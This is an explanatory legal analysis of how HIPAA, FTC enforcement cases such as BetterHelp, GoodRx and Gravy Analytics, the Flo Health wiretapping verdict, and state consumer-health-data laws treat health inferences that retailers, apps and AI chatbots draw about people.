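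A provider is a covered entity only if it sends health information electronically as part of a standard transaction, such as an insurance claim. A therapist who takes only cash and never deals with insurers electronically may be outside HIPAA. Business associates include companies that analyse data for a covered entity, and those companies' subcontractors.

If a hospital's software estimates from missed appointments and nurses' notes that a patient has a 0.7 probability of depression, HIPAA protects that estimate even though she never supplied it and may not know about it. The estimate is protected health information because the hospital created it, it relates to her mental health and it is in a file with her name on it. The definition does not require the information to be true, and it allows for predictions because it includes future health.

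The access rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) also let her ask to see the score if the hospital uses it to make decisions about her. She can request a correction, but the hospital may refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete. She would then face much the same difficulty as a caller in Europe who disputes an anger score.

The shop's pregnancy score is outside HIPAA because a retailer is not a covered entity. If the shop has a pharmacy, the pharmacy normally is covered, since dispensing prescription drugs counts as health care. The shop can designate the pharmacy as a separate health care component and keep the rest of the company outside HIPAA. The pharmacy then can't give the marketing department a list of women with prescriptions for prenatal vitamins, but the marketing department can still infer pregnancy from purchases of unscented lotion.

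Whether HIPAA protects the customer's anger score from the call depends on whose call centre it is. If she rings her health insurer to dispute a medical bill, a score stored with the call arguably relates to payment for her care. HIPAA may then protect it, even though the GDPR would treat it as ordinary personal data. HIPAA does not protect the worker's score, because the definition of protected health information excludes employment records that a covered entity holds as an employer. For the same reason, the nervousness score from the interview is outside HIPAA even if the employer is a hospital.

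### From the clinic to a chatbot

An AI inference can gain or lose protection under HIPAA even if the inference itself stays the same. One example is a 0.7 probability of depression that an AI tool estimates from a patient's notes entered by a psychiatrist.

OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists products, including ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Clinicians, that clinics can use under a business associate agreement, a contract that commits the vendor to protect the data as HIPAA requires. If the psychiatrist uses one of these, OpenAI is a business associate, and HIPAA protects the score on OpenAI's servers as well as in the hospital's files. The agreement does not cover every function, so coverage can vary within a single product. OpenAI tells customers not to enter protected health information when they use "improved memory", which draws on past chats, or tasks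 that start automatically when something happens in a connected app.

The patient then downloads her record, including the score. HIPAA gives her the right to a copy but places no duties on her, so it stops protecting that copy as soon as she downloads it. The hospital's own copy remains protected. If she has the hospital send the record straight to an app, protection ends when the app receives it, unless the app's maker works for the hospital. HIPAA defines business associates to include companies that offer personal health records on a covered entity's behalf. It can therefore cover an app that a hospital supplies but not the same app when a patient chooses it herself.

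Finally, she connects the record to ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health to a limited group in January 2026, and its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a wider US release on 23 July. The service can read medical records and Apple Health data. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* states that the service is not intended for clinical use and comes without a business associate agreement.

| Condition | Hospital's score, in its own files | Hospital's score, uploaded to ChatGPT | New score by a consumer chatbot |
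|---|---|---|---|
| Relates to a person's health | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Identifies the person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Created or received by a provider, plan, employer or clearinghouse | Yes | Yes | No |
| Held by a covered entity or business associate | Yes | No | No |

The uploaded score still fits the wording of the first three conditions, but the Privacy Rule does not bind anyone who holds that copy. HHS accepted this limit when it wrote the rules. In commentary reprinted in Bricker's *HIPAA Regulations*, HHS explained that it has jurisdiction only over the listed entities, although many others use identifiable health information.

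Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), told The Record that uploading medical records removes their HIPAA protection and leaves OpenAI bound only by its own promises. An article excerpted in EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026) goes further, saying that OpenAI's terms govern the data "entirely". That is too strong, because OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* acknowledges that some of the data may be "consumer health data" under Washington and Nevada law, and the law firm Hooper Lundy points out that federal rules on health data breaches may also apply.

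The promises still matter a great deal, and they have already changed. In July, OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models on connected records or on conversations that use them, regardless of the user's settings. Under the notice of 19 November, the records themselves are still excluded, but conversations that refer to them, "and content derived from it", may be used to improve OpenAI's models, depending on the user's settings. A hospital's file would stay out of training, but ChatGPT's remark that the file suggests a relapse of depression might be included. Users can switch this off, but the inference now has weaker protection than the record it is based on.

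A hospital can't loosen the Privacy Rule's requirements by changing the privacy policy on its website. But the rule does let hospitals use patient records for treatment, billing and many of their own operations without the patient's consent.

### Guessing why someone visited a web page

Many of hospitals' public web pages about particular illnesses contain tracking code from outside companies. The code may record which page a visitor viewed and their IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. A December 2022 HHS bulletin treated this combination as protected health information when the page dealt with specific health conditions or providers.

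In March 2024, HHS narrowed its bulletin on online tracking, so that an IP address combined with a visit to a public health webpage counted as protected health information only if the visit related to the visitor's own health. HHS gave the example of two people looking at a hospital's list of cancer services, a student writing a term paper and a person with a brain tumour who wants a second opinion. The tracking code records the same information about both, but only the second person's is protected.

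The American Hospital Association and others sued, and in *American Hospital Association, et al. v. Xavier Becerra, et al* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas held that HHS had exceeded its authority. The judge wrote that HIPAA does not require hospitals to know why somebody visits a page. Because hospitals cannot know this, they would have had to treat every such visit as protected to be safe.

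Much of the judgment concerns the words "relates to". HHS argued that common sense suggests some visitors come for their own health. The judge accepted this and said he would not disagree even if HHS claimed that most do. He found that this made no difference, because Congress had written "relates to" and not "may relate to". The CJEU, by contrast, required only "a certain degree of probability" that a medicine was for the customer who ordered it.

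On this reasoning, more accurate software would not strengthen HHS's case. Even if a model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy which visitors were patients, a record of the visit would still be unprotected because the visitor's purpose would still be a guess.

The judge also held that the data failed the requirement to identify an individual. This holding is less convincing because the definition requires information that could identify the person, and an IP address sometimes can. The data could not establish that the person was ill, but that question belongs under the separate "relates to" requirement. The judge conflated the two requirements when he wrote that a person's identity plus a search about a condition does not equal the fact that the person has the condition.

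Read very broadly, that formula would also cast doubt on HIPAA's protection of the hospital's depression score, since a probability of 0.7 does not establish that a patient is depressed. But the score is a statement about her mental health that a provider created, while the browsing record is only raw input that somebody might use to produce such a statement. If a hospital's software then labeled a named visitor "probable Alzheimer's", there would be a strong argument that HIPAA protects the label, though the court did not have to decide that question.

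The order vacated only the part of the bulletin that applied HIPAA to an IP address combined with a visit to a public page about specific conditions or providers, and the judge refused a permanent injunction. HHS's guidance on patient portals and other pages behind a login remains in effect. Its guidance on public pages where people book appointments or enter their symptoms does too, because visitors to those pages supply the reason for their visit. HHS withdrew its appeal on 29 August 2024, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Shortly After Its Online Tracking Technologies Bulletin Is Declared Unlawful*.

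### Psychotherapy notes

The Privacy Rule mostly treats all protected health information alike, whether it concerns a sprained ankle or schizophrenia. The main exception is psychotherapy notes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Privacy of Individually Identifiable Health Information* (2018) defines these as notes that a mental health professional makes to record or analyse what was said in a counselling session, and keeps separate from the rest of the medical record.

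A therapist generally needs the patient's written authorisation before anyone else can use or see psychotherapy notes, even for treatment or billing. Exceptions include training students and preventing a serious threat to someone's safety. Patients have no right under HIPAA to see these notes.

HIPAA gives psychotherapy notes extra protection, but its definition of them excludes test results and any summary of the diagnosis, symptoms, prognosis or progress. A depression score that software derives from the notes would therefore usually get only ordinary protection, although it may be the most damaging thing an employer or insurer could learn from them. A session summary that an AI scribe puts in the main record would also usually get only ordinary protection. HIPAA provides neither level of protection for what a person tells a consumer chatbot, even if she would have told a therapist the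 same thing.

### De-identified records

HIPAA no longer applies to records once an organisation has de-identified them, and the organisation may then share or sell them. The Privacy Rule allows two methods of de-identification. In the first, the organisation removes 18 types of identifier, such as names, email addresses and most dates, and must not know of any way to identify a patient from what remains. In the second, a statistical expert determines that the risk of identification is very small.

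IP addresses are among the 18 identifiers. This makes it odd that the Texas court called the hospitals' browsing data "inherently de-identified".

Software can still infer identifiers after they have been removed, as Staab and colleagues found with anonymised Reddit comments. Doctors' notes also contain clues, such as a patient's work or family.

A few such clues can be enough to identify a patient. The first method lets a hospital keep a patient's sex, year of birth and the first three digits of her postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. An area of about that size has roughly 125 women born in any one year. Suppose one in 25 of them is a nurse, and a model infers from the notes that the patient is a nurse. That leaves five women. If one of those five grew up abroad, and the model infers that the patient did too, only one is left. If each inference is right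 85 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both are right only about 72 per cent of the time, but that could still be enough for a blackmailer or a suspicious employer.

The expert method can account for this, because the expert must consider what a recipient could learn by combining the records with other available information. But an expert who made a finding in 2020 could not have considered the language models of 2026.

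De-identified records can also affect people who are not in them. A company could buy such records, train a model to recognise early signs of depression and run it on its own named customers. It would not have to identify any patient, and the customers' scores would never be protected health information. De-identification is meant to hide who the patients were, so it does not prevent this use even when it works perfectly.

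### Extending or replacing HIPAA

Senator Bill Cassidy introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act in November 2025. It would apply rules modelled on HIPAA's to companies that now fall outside it, such as makers of health apps and smartwatches. The case for the bill is that a patient's record is just as sensitive after she uploads it, and the company that receives it should have duties that it can't change on its own. Companies and hospitals are also familiar with how HIPAA works.

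Health privacy rules are much harder to apply to a general chatbot than to a smartwatch. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. In an early trial of its dedicated health section, over 70 per cent of health conversations took place elsewhere in the service. Rules for that section alone would miss most of these conversations, while rules for the whole service would extend medical-record duties to unrelated requests, such as those for recipes. Small developers would struggle with the cost of compliance, and patients might lose tools that help them make sense of records scattered across several hospitals. Privacy advocates also have reason to hesitate, because a chatbot company that could use data for its "operations" as freely as a hospital can might argue that these include improving its models.

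The alternative is a general privacy law that protects health information no matter who holds it. The United States has none, as privacy lawyer Andrew Crawford points out in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). The American Privacy Rights Act, a 2024 bill that Congress did not pass, would have set stricter rules for data that describe or reveal a person's health. Businesses have generally wanted a federal law to override state privacy laws, and states with strong laws have resisted.

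Extending HIPAA would help patients who upload their medical records, but it would do little for shoppers unless Congress treated retailers like clinics. A general privacy law could cover both groups, but American courts would then have to decide when a shopping basket "reveals" a pregnancy, a question the CJEU has not fully settled either. Until Congress acts, people whose data HIPAA doesn't cover have to rely on federal consumer protection law and state law.

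## Health inferences in federal consumer protection cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against most companies that HIPAA does not cover, including retailers, app makers and chatbot operators. Its main power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Section 5 does not mention health, so the FTC can act without first classifying an inference as health data. It must show that the company misled or harmed people.

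### Deception and unfairness

A company deceives consumers if a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead people who interpret it reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. Suppose the operator in the chat example promises to keep conversations private and then gives advertisers a list of users its classifier flagged. That is deception whether or not the flags are accurate, because the users relied on the promise. An operator that made no promise would be harder to accuse of deception, although leaving out an important fact can also mislead.

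Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A company can therefore engage in an unfair practice without having made a promise. Gordon Rees' *FTC Issues Landmark Decision Involving Online Therapy Provider* notes that violations often involve both deception and unfairness.

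In the shop, the customer can't avoid an inference she doesn't know about, and a few coupons are a modest benefit. Injury is harder to show. The FTC's 1980 policy on unfairness mainly covers harm to people's money, health or safety, and does not ordinarily count emotional distress, so a badly timed coupon probably doesn't cause enough injury. The injury would be obvious if the retailer sold the score to her employer and she lost her job.

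The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It typically negotiates an order instead, and can seek fines if the company later breaks it.

### The Health Breach Notification Rule

The FTC can seek fines for a first violation under a second law. That law, the FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024), requires companies outside HIPAA that offer personal health records to tell users, the agency and sometimes the media about a breach of unsecured health data. According to AHIMA's *FTC Health Breach Notification Final Rule* (2024), the amended rule covers app vendors and makers of wearable devices, which the original 2009 version left out.

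JD Supra's *FTC's Updated Health Data Breach Rule* explains that a breach can be an unauthorised disclosure as well as a hack, so an app that deliberately sends users' health data to an advertising company without their permission must report a breach.

In its commentary on the amendments, the FTC says the rule covers diagnoses and medications, health information derived from people's use of apps and websites, and "emergent health data", which companies infer from information unrelated to health, such as location and recent purchases (Faegre Drinker, *FTC Updates Health Breach Notification Rule*, 2024). The shop's pregnancy score fits the description of emergent health data almost exactly.

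The shop is still outside the rule because it does not offer personal health records. A personal health record must be able to draw information from several sources, and the FTC's commentary requires the service to relate more than tangentially to health. A fertility app that inferred pregnancy from the same purchases of lotion and supplements could be covered. Protection therefore depends on who holds the inference, as it does under HIPAA. ChatGPT Health, which combines medical records with Apple Health data, looks much more like a personal health record than a supermarket's loyalty scheme does.

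Even where the rule applies, it only requires notice after an unauthorised disclosure. An app can draw the inference and use it to choose what to show the user without triggering the rule. In 2024, the penalty for failing to give notice was up to $51,744 per violation.

The broad reading may not last, because Andrew Ferguson, one of two commissioners who dissented from the amendments, is now the FTC's chairman. He and Melissa Holyoak thought the new definitions went beyond the statute and covered too many apps, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *FTC Issues Final Version of Revised Health Breach Notification Rule*.

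### When using a service implies a condition

In the first group of cases, knowing that someone had used a service, or bought something through it, was enough to draw the health inference without a model.

BetterHelp sells online counselling. Its questionnaire for new users asked, among other things, whether they had been in therapy before, and the company repeatedly promised to keep their answers private. According to the FTC's complaint, it then gave email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. The FTC lawyer Lesley Fair writes that in 2017 BetterHelp uploaded the email addresses of nearly two million current and former clients to Facebook to show them ads asking them to refer their friends.

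The FTC treated the email addresses that BetterHelp shared as health information because they indicated that their owners were seeking mental health services, as Akerman's *FTC Cracks Down on BetterHelp's Sharing of Health Information for Advertising* explains. Norway's data protection authority used the same logic when it treated the use of Grindr as data about sexual orientation. Between 2017 and 2018, Facebook matched more than four million of the BetterHelp addresses to Facebook accounts, so it could link the inference to specific account holders.

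BetterHelp also had Facebook look for other people who resembled its clients. These people had never visited BetterHelp, so Facebook's guess that they might want therapy was more of an inference than anything the clients' addresses implied. The FTC's case was about the clients' data and did not treat the guesses about other people as a separate violation.

The FTC's complaint against BetterHelp contained two counts of unfairness and six of deception, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. One unfairness count, which the firm calls a novel theory, alleged that BetterHelp failed to protect the privacy of health information. BetterHelp settled in 2023. The FTC announced that the final order required the company to pay $7.8 million and banned it from sharing health data for advertising.

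GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, is closer to the pharmacy in *Lindenapotheke*. According to the FTC's 2023 complaint, it compiled lists of users who had bought particular medicines, such as drugs for heart disease and high blood pressure, uploaded their contact details to Facebook, and targeted them with health-related advertisements. A person who buys blood-pressure tablets has probably not told GoodRx that she has high blood pressure, but almost anyone could infer it from the purchase.

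The FTC charged GoodRx with deception, unfairness and breaking the Health Breach Notification Rule. GoodRx was the first company the FTC had charged with breaking that rule. GoodRx agreed to a $1.5 million penalty and a ban on sharing health data with outside companies for advertising.

Cerebral, a mental health service, settled similar charges in 2024 after sending data about nearly 3.2 million people to companies such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok. Flo Health, which makes a period-tracking app, settled in 2021 over sharing data that revealed users' periods and pregnancies. The order required Flo to notify users and get their permission before sharing health information again, according to MediaPost's *Meta Violated California Wiretap Law, Jury Finds*.

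### Segments built from location

Most companies in the second group had no direct relationship with the people whose data they handled. They bought or collected location data from phones, then sold it or used it to sort people into audience segments, which are lists of people who share a trait that advertisers want to target.

The data broker Kochava sold location data that linked each phone's movements to an advertising identifier. In 2022 the FTC sued it for unfairness alone, arguing that a buyer could follow a phone from an abortion clinic to its owner's home. A federal judge in Idaho dismissed the complaint in May 2023 but allowed the FTC to file an amended one.

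One of his reasons was that Kochava sold data from which others might infer private facts, but did not disclose the facts themselves. He wrote that such inferences are often unreliable, which in his view made the intrusion on privacy less serious.

The CJEU, by contrast, protects people even when the inference is false. The judge was right that such inferences are often false, but unfairness is supposed to depend on harm, and a false inference can do as much harm as a true one.

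The FTC's amended complaint alleged that Kochava also linked phones to names, home addresses and other traits, and sold segments based on them. In February 2024 the judge let that version proceed. He did not decide whether Kochava had broken the law, so neither ruling imposed a sanction.

The FTC's case against Gravy Analytics dealt most directly with inferences. The company and its subsidiary Venntel collected location data from about a billion devices. According to the December 2024 complaint, Gravy drew virtual boundaries around places and events, and sold lists of people who had attended events related to medical conditions or visited places of worship. One count alleged that selling sensitive inferences, including those about people's medical decisions, was unfair in itself. Two other counts concerned the sale of sensitive locations and the failure to verify that people had consented.

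Gravy settled under an order that bans it from selling or using data about visits to sensitive places, such as medical facilities, with some exceptions for national security and law enforcement. The order also required Gravy to delete its past location data and the products it had built from that data, unless it obtained consent or made the data anonymous.

InMarket used people's movements to sort them into nearly 2,000 segments, including one called "wealthy and not healthy". Mobilewalla offered segments such as pregnant women. It gathered much of its data from real-time advertising auctions like the ones in the Xandr case.

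### What the orders forbid

All seven companies in the table settled, so no court tested the FTC's theories against them.

| Company, year of final order | Input | Inference | Main legal grounds | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flo Health, 2021 | Activity in a period tracker | Periods, pregnancy | Deception | Notice to users, consent before sharing |
| GoodRx, 2023 | Drug purchases, contact details | Illness the drug treats | Breach rule, deception, unfairness | $1.5 million, ban on sharing for advertising |
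| BetterHelp, 2023 | Email addresses, questionnaire answers | Need for therapy | Deception, unfairness | $7.8 million, ban on sharing for advertising |
| Cerebral, 2024 | Patients' contact and health details | Mental illness or its treatment | Deception, unfairness | Over $7 million, ban on most advertising uses |
| InMarket, 2024 | Location, purchases | Health, religion, family life | Unfairness, deception | Ban on selling precise location and on sensitive segments |
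| Gravy Analytics, 2025 | Location | Medical decisions, religion, politics | Unfairness | Ban on selling or using sensitive location data |
| Mobilewalla, 2025 | Location, auction data | Pregnancy, religion | Unfairness | Ban on selling sensitive location data, limits on auction data |

The orders in the first group mainly restrict sharing. BetterHelp is still allowed to infer that a visitor probably wants therapy and to act on that inference itself. Cerebral's order also restricts how the company uses patients' data for advertising.

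The location orders come closer to forbidding health inferences. Gravy may not use visits to medical facilities in its products, so it can't infer anyone's health from them. InMarket may not sell a product that categorises people by such visits. But each ban applies to one company and one type of data. Gravy's order would not stop a retailer from inferring pregnancy from lotion purchases, and it might not stop Gravy from doing the same if it bought purchase records.

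No settled case was based on an inference alone. In the first group, every company had broken a promise. In the second, the FTC could point to people who had never meaningfully agreed to have their location collected. Gravy comes closest, because the FTC alleged in its count on inferences a separate violation that did not depend on a lie, but those inferences still came from data that the FTC considered improperly obtained.

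Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted for the Gravy settlement but dissented from that count and from a similar one against Mobilewalla. He argued that the FTC Act can require a company to get consent for the data but does not limit how it analyses lawfully acquired data. This argument has some merit, because businesses routinely draw conclusions about customers, and a rule against "sensitive" conclusions would need a list of them, which Congress has never written.

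The majority's view fits the statutory test better, though. The test depends on whether a practice injures people and whether they can avoid it, and a list of people with a medical condition can injure them no matter how the seller obtained the data behind it. By choosing to use a loyalty card, a customer does not agree to be put on a list of pregnant women. But with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC is unlikely to pursue a retailer that collected its purchase records honestly, broke no promises and did not share the score.

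### Frasco v. Flo Health

The FTC Act does not let individuals sue, so users who want compensation must sue under another law. Users of Flo's app sued under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a wiretapping law from the 1960s. Section 632 of that act forbids using an electronic device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication without the consent of everyone involved.

Flo had built its app with a software development kit from Meta, a package of ready-made code that reports what people do in an app. According to the *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, new users had to answer questions about their goal, last period, cycle length and year of birth. Each time a user tapped "Next", Flo's code called Meta's code, which recorded the answer and sent it to Meta with identifiers that could link it to a Facebook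 profile.

Meta learned whether a user wanted to get pregnant, but for the questions about her period and cycle, it learned only whether she knew the answer. It also received Flo's own calculation of where she was in her cycle, such as day 16 and "after fertility window". That calculation is an inference rather than something she typed, and it was arguably more revealing than most of her answers.

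Google and the analytics company Flurry settled before the trial, and Flo settled during it. The users had also sued Flo under California's medical confidentiality law, but Judge James Donato saw "an insurmountable problem" because the evidence did not fit the statute's definitions of a patient, a health care provider or medical information. The wiretapping claim against Meta did not depend on those definitions. On 1 August 2025, the jury unanimously found Meta liable after about three hours of deliberation.

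Meta argued that it had received only a separate message from Flo about what users had done. The judge rejected this argument because Meta's code captured the exchange as it happened. He treated Flo's calculation as the other half of a conversation between the user and the app, adopting a phrase from the users' expert witness. The inference had legal protection because Flo was communicating it to the user when Meta recorded it.

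Section 632 does not apply to what the judge called "secondhand repetition". If Flo had worked out a user's cycle day, stored it and sold it to Meta a week later, the sale would probably not have been eavesdropping, although Meta would have learned the same thing. Meta also would not have violated Section 632 by inferring her pregnancy from her posts and clicks on Facebook. The violation was complete as soon as Meta's code made the recording, even if Meta never inferred anything from it. A law like this protects people from uninvited listeners but does little about a company they knowingly talk to, such as the operator in the chat.

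In September 2025, the judge refused to overturn the verdict. The act provides for $5,000 per violation without proof of financial loss, and the users' lawyers estimated there could be 1.6 million claimants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025). That would total $8 billion. By comparison, BetterHelp paid about $1.11 for each of the seven million people whose information it allegedly shared.

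Meta was preparing an appeal that month, according to *Meta Set To Appeal Flo Privacy Verdict As Users Seek Billions* (Grande, 2025). On 29 October the judge said he would approve the other companies' settlements, which total $59.5 million, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*. Google is paying $48 million of that, Flo $8 million and Flurry $3.5 million (Levine, 2025, *$59.5M Flo Health App Privacy Settlement for Past Users in the U.S*). Meta's damages were still unsettled in August 2026, when *Meta's litigation bill mounts; next legal hit could reach $6 billion* (Dinzeo and Swift, 2026) put the possible total at $6 billion.

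A jury verdict does not bind other courts, which have split on similar claims. In July 2026, another California federal court refused to let users sue the advertising company Magnite as a group under the same act, because it would have had to examine whether each user had suffered a real injury (Mayer Brown's *California District Court Relies on Popa v. Microsoft to Deny Class Certification* (2026)). A California federal judge has since certified four classes of Facebook users who accuse Meta of collecting health information through tracking tools on health care providers' websites (Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*).

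### Chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots work, including how they "use or share personal information obtained through users' conversations", according to its announcement. The agency used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. The question about personal information could cover a label such as "lonely" or "suicidal" if a company derives it from a conversation and shares it.

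As of June 2026, the FTC had not released the report on its chatbot study. Ferguson said that month that the study would inform the agency's enforcement strategy and possible legislation (Miller and Swift, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*, 2026). The agency's proposed policy statement on chatbots, which it opened for comment in July, concerns political bias (PYMNTS, *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots*, 2026).

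The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, CBS News reported on 30 September in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), the investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts, but neither CBS nor ABC described the specific conduct. The investigation may be unrelated to inferences about users.

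If the FTC does bring a case about such inferences, the easiest ground would be a broken promise. In 2024 it warned AI companies that quietly loosening their privacy terms to use more data could be unfair or deceptive, particularly if they applied the new terms to data they already held. A chatbot company that promised not to train on health conversations could therefore face an FTC case if it changed its policy and trained on old ones. A company that inferred users' moods after telling them from the start that it would do so would face much less legal risk under Section 5.

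## Consumer health data in US state law

Several states protect "consumer health data", which is health information held by companies that HIPAA does not cover. These laws do not require a broken promise or a provable injury, one of which the FTC usually needs before it can act on a health inference. Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2025) lists Washington, Nevada and Connecticut as the states with broad laws of this kind. Colorado and California cover similar inferences through their general privacy laws.

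### Washington's definition

The *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) defines consumer health data as personal information that is reasonably linkable to a consumer and "identifies the consumer's past, present, or future physical or mental health status". It lists thirteen examples of health status, including diagnoses, symptoms, prescribed medication and reproductive health. The last example is inferred data, which is information that a company derives from non-health information, by algorithms or any other means, and processes "to associate or identify a consumer" with one of the other twelve.

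The word "associate" in Washington's My Health My Data Act supports protecting a retailer's estimate that a customer has a 0.7 probability of being pregnant. The estimate arguably doesn't identify her as pregnant, but it does associate her with pregnancy. Guidance from the Washington State Office of the Attorney General removes most of the doubt by giving a retailer's "pregnancy prediction score" as an example of protected data. The guidance is not legal advice and does not bind courts, but the same office enforces the Act.

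According to the guidance, buying toilet paper or deodorant does not ordinarily create consumer health data, and a purchase of non-prescription medicine counts only if the company infers something about the buyer's health from it. The record of an order for hay fever tablets, which would be health data in Germany under *Lindenapotheke*, is therefore not consumer health data in Washington unless the seller draws such an inference.

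Hintze, a privacy lawyer who has written a series of articles on the Act, objects that this answer on medicines "does not tell the whole story". The statute gives him some support, because it protects data that identify a consumer "seeking health care services" and defines those services to include the "use or purchase of medication", without the word "prescribed". On that reading, every order for hay fever tablets would be protected, as in Germany.

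### Consent before the inference

Washington's law unusually defines "collect" to include "infer" and "derive". A company may collect consumer health data only with the consumer's consent for a specified purpose, or as far as necessary to provide something the consumer has requested. A retailer therefore needs a customer's consent before it uses her lotion purchases to estimate whether she is pregnant, even if it never shows anyone the result, because she has not requested that estimate. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

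Sharing the score with another company requires separate consent, unless it's necessary for something she requested. Selling it requires a signed authorisation that names the buyer and expires after a year, and the seller can't make its services conditional on her signature. In practice this comes close to a ban on selling lists of pregnant women, because a data broker with 30 buyers would need every woman on the list to approve all 30 by name.

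The Act also directly restricts the use of location data, a raw input for health inferences. It prohibits anyone from setting up a virtual boundary within 2,000 feet of a place that provides in-person health care in order to track patients, collect their health data or send them related advertisements, even with their consent.

Consumers can see their data, get a list of the companies that received it, and have it deleted, including from backups. Deletion could be more useful than the GDPR's right to correction because consumers don't have to prove that a score is wrong.

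The Act has no minimum company size. It protects Washington residents and anyone whose health data a company collects in the state, which could include a Texan if the retailer runs its model in Washington. It does not protect people acting in an employment context, which excludes the call-centre worker and probably the candidate in the interview. It also exempts information governed by HIPAA or certain other federal laws, including the main financial privacy law.

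### Suicidal intent and moods

A label saying that a chat shows suicidal intent is a clear example of information about mental health status. It is less clear whether the operator may create that label without the user's consent. A user of a counselling app has arguably requested a service that requires detecting suicidal intent, but someone who asks a general assistant for help with a spreadsheet has not.

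The Act lets companies process health data without consent to deal with fraud, harassment, security incidents and illegal activity, but saving a life is not on the list. This omission is awkward for chatbot operators, who are expected under some states' safety laws to respond to users who talk about suicide. Their safest course is to ask for consent at sign-up.

The Act does not define "mental health status", so it is unclear whether the phrase covers a person's mood. The list of examples is open-ended, and Privacy + Security Academy's *The Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) warns that the definition could cover any data arguably related to health, wellness, nutrition or fitness. But the legislature's findings refer to "health conditions or attempts to obtain health care services", which would not include an hour of irritation.

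The Attorney General's guidance treats an app that tracks perspiration as collecting consumer health data, although sweating is not an illness. By analogy, an app that records a user's low moods every day would be covered even if the user has no disorder. A note that a caller sounded angry about a bill reveals almost nothing about the caller's health, so it is more like a record of a deodorant purchase, which the guidance ordinarily does not count as consumer health data.

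Washington's Act may still protect the caller because it automatically counts biometric data as consumer health data. Its examples of biometric data include voice recordings from which software could extract an identifying template. A clear recording of the call could require consent because it could identify the caller, even if the more intrusive anger score drawn from it does not. The GDPR can treat a bank's voiceprints and mood scores in a similar way.

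### Definitions that depend on use

Nevada's Senate Bill 370 took effect on 31 March 2024, the same day as the main duties in Washington's law. Like Washington's law, it mentions inferred data and machine learning, but it protects only information that a company "uses to identify" a consumer's health status. Connecticut's 2023 amendments to its privacy act likewise define consumer health data as personal data that a company uses to identify a physical or mental health condition or diagnosis.

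A use-based test does not cover a grocer who delivers a gluten-free loaf without analysing the order. If a retailer uses lotion purchases to work out who is pregnant, however, those purchases become consumer health data, and the law can cover them as well as the resulting pregnancy score.

Companies can try to avoid rules based on use, such as Nevada's, by relabelling what they do. Nevada excludes information used to identify shopping habits or interests, unless the company uses it to identify a specific health status. Suppose a retailer renames its pregnancy score "interest in baby products". The exclusion probably applies if the model predicts who will buy nappies and scores grandparents as highly as pregnant women. It should not apply if the model still estimates pregnancy under the new name, but a regulator would have to examine the model to find out.

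Colorado's privacy rules define a "sensitive data inference" as one that a company draws from personal data and uses to indicate a trait such as a person's religion, sexual orientation, or physical or mental health condition. In the rules' example, location data may not be sensitive in general, but a company makes a sensitive data inference if it uses the data to infer that someone visited a reproductive health clinic, and from that infers something about her health. The company needs consent for this inference, as it would for a diagnosis the person supplied.

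Colorado allows an exception for people over 13 if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer. The company must also delete both the inference and the underlying data within 24 hours, share them with no one, including its own contractors, and use them for nothing else. A chatbot that detected signs of suicidal intent, displayed a helpline number and then deleted the conversation might qualify, but one that keeps its users' chat history or runs on another company's servers would not.

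### California's right to see inferences

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) covers more kinds of inference than the other four states' laws, but restricts them less. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, "psychological trends", behaviour, attitudes, intelligence or abilities. These inferences need not concern health. Since 2023 the act has also fully covered employees and job applicants, so their anger or nervousness scores are personal information if a covered business stores them in a profile.

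In March 2022 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, issued a formal opinion that consumers have a right to see inferences that a business has generated internally about them. The right applies whether the business drew the inferences from the consumer's own data, a data broker or public records. The business need not reveal a trade secret such as its algorithm, but it must justify any claim that the inference itself is a trade secret if it withholds it for that reason. The opinion gives a shopper a good claim to see a pregnancy score that a retailer has assigned her, though it is only persuasive authority and does not bind courts.

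The consumer may not be able to have the score deleted under the CCPA, though, because the law's general right to deletion covers information that a business collected "from the consumer", and a business can argue that it produced the score itself. Washington's right to deletion covers all consumer health data concerning her.

In California, personal information that a business collects and analyses about someone's health also counts as sensitive. Consumers have a right to limit its use, but the business doesn't need their consent first, so a retailer can score customers on their health until they exercise that right.

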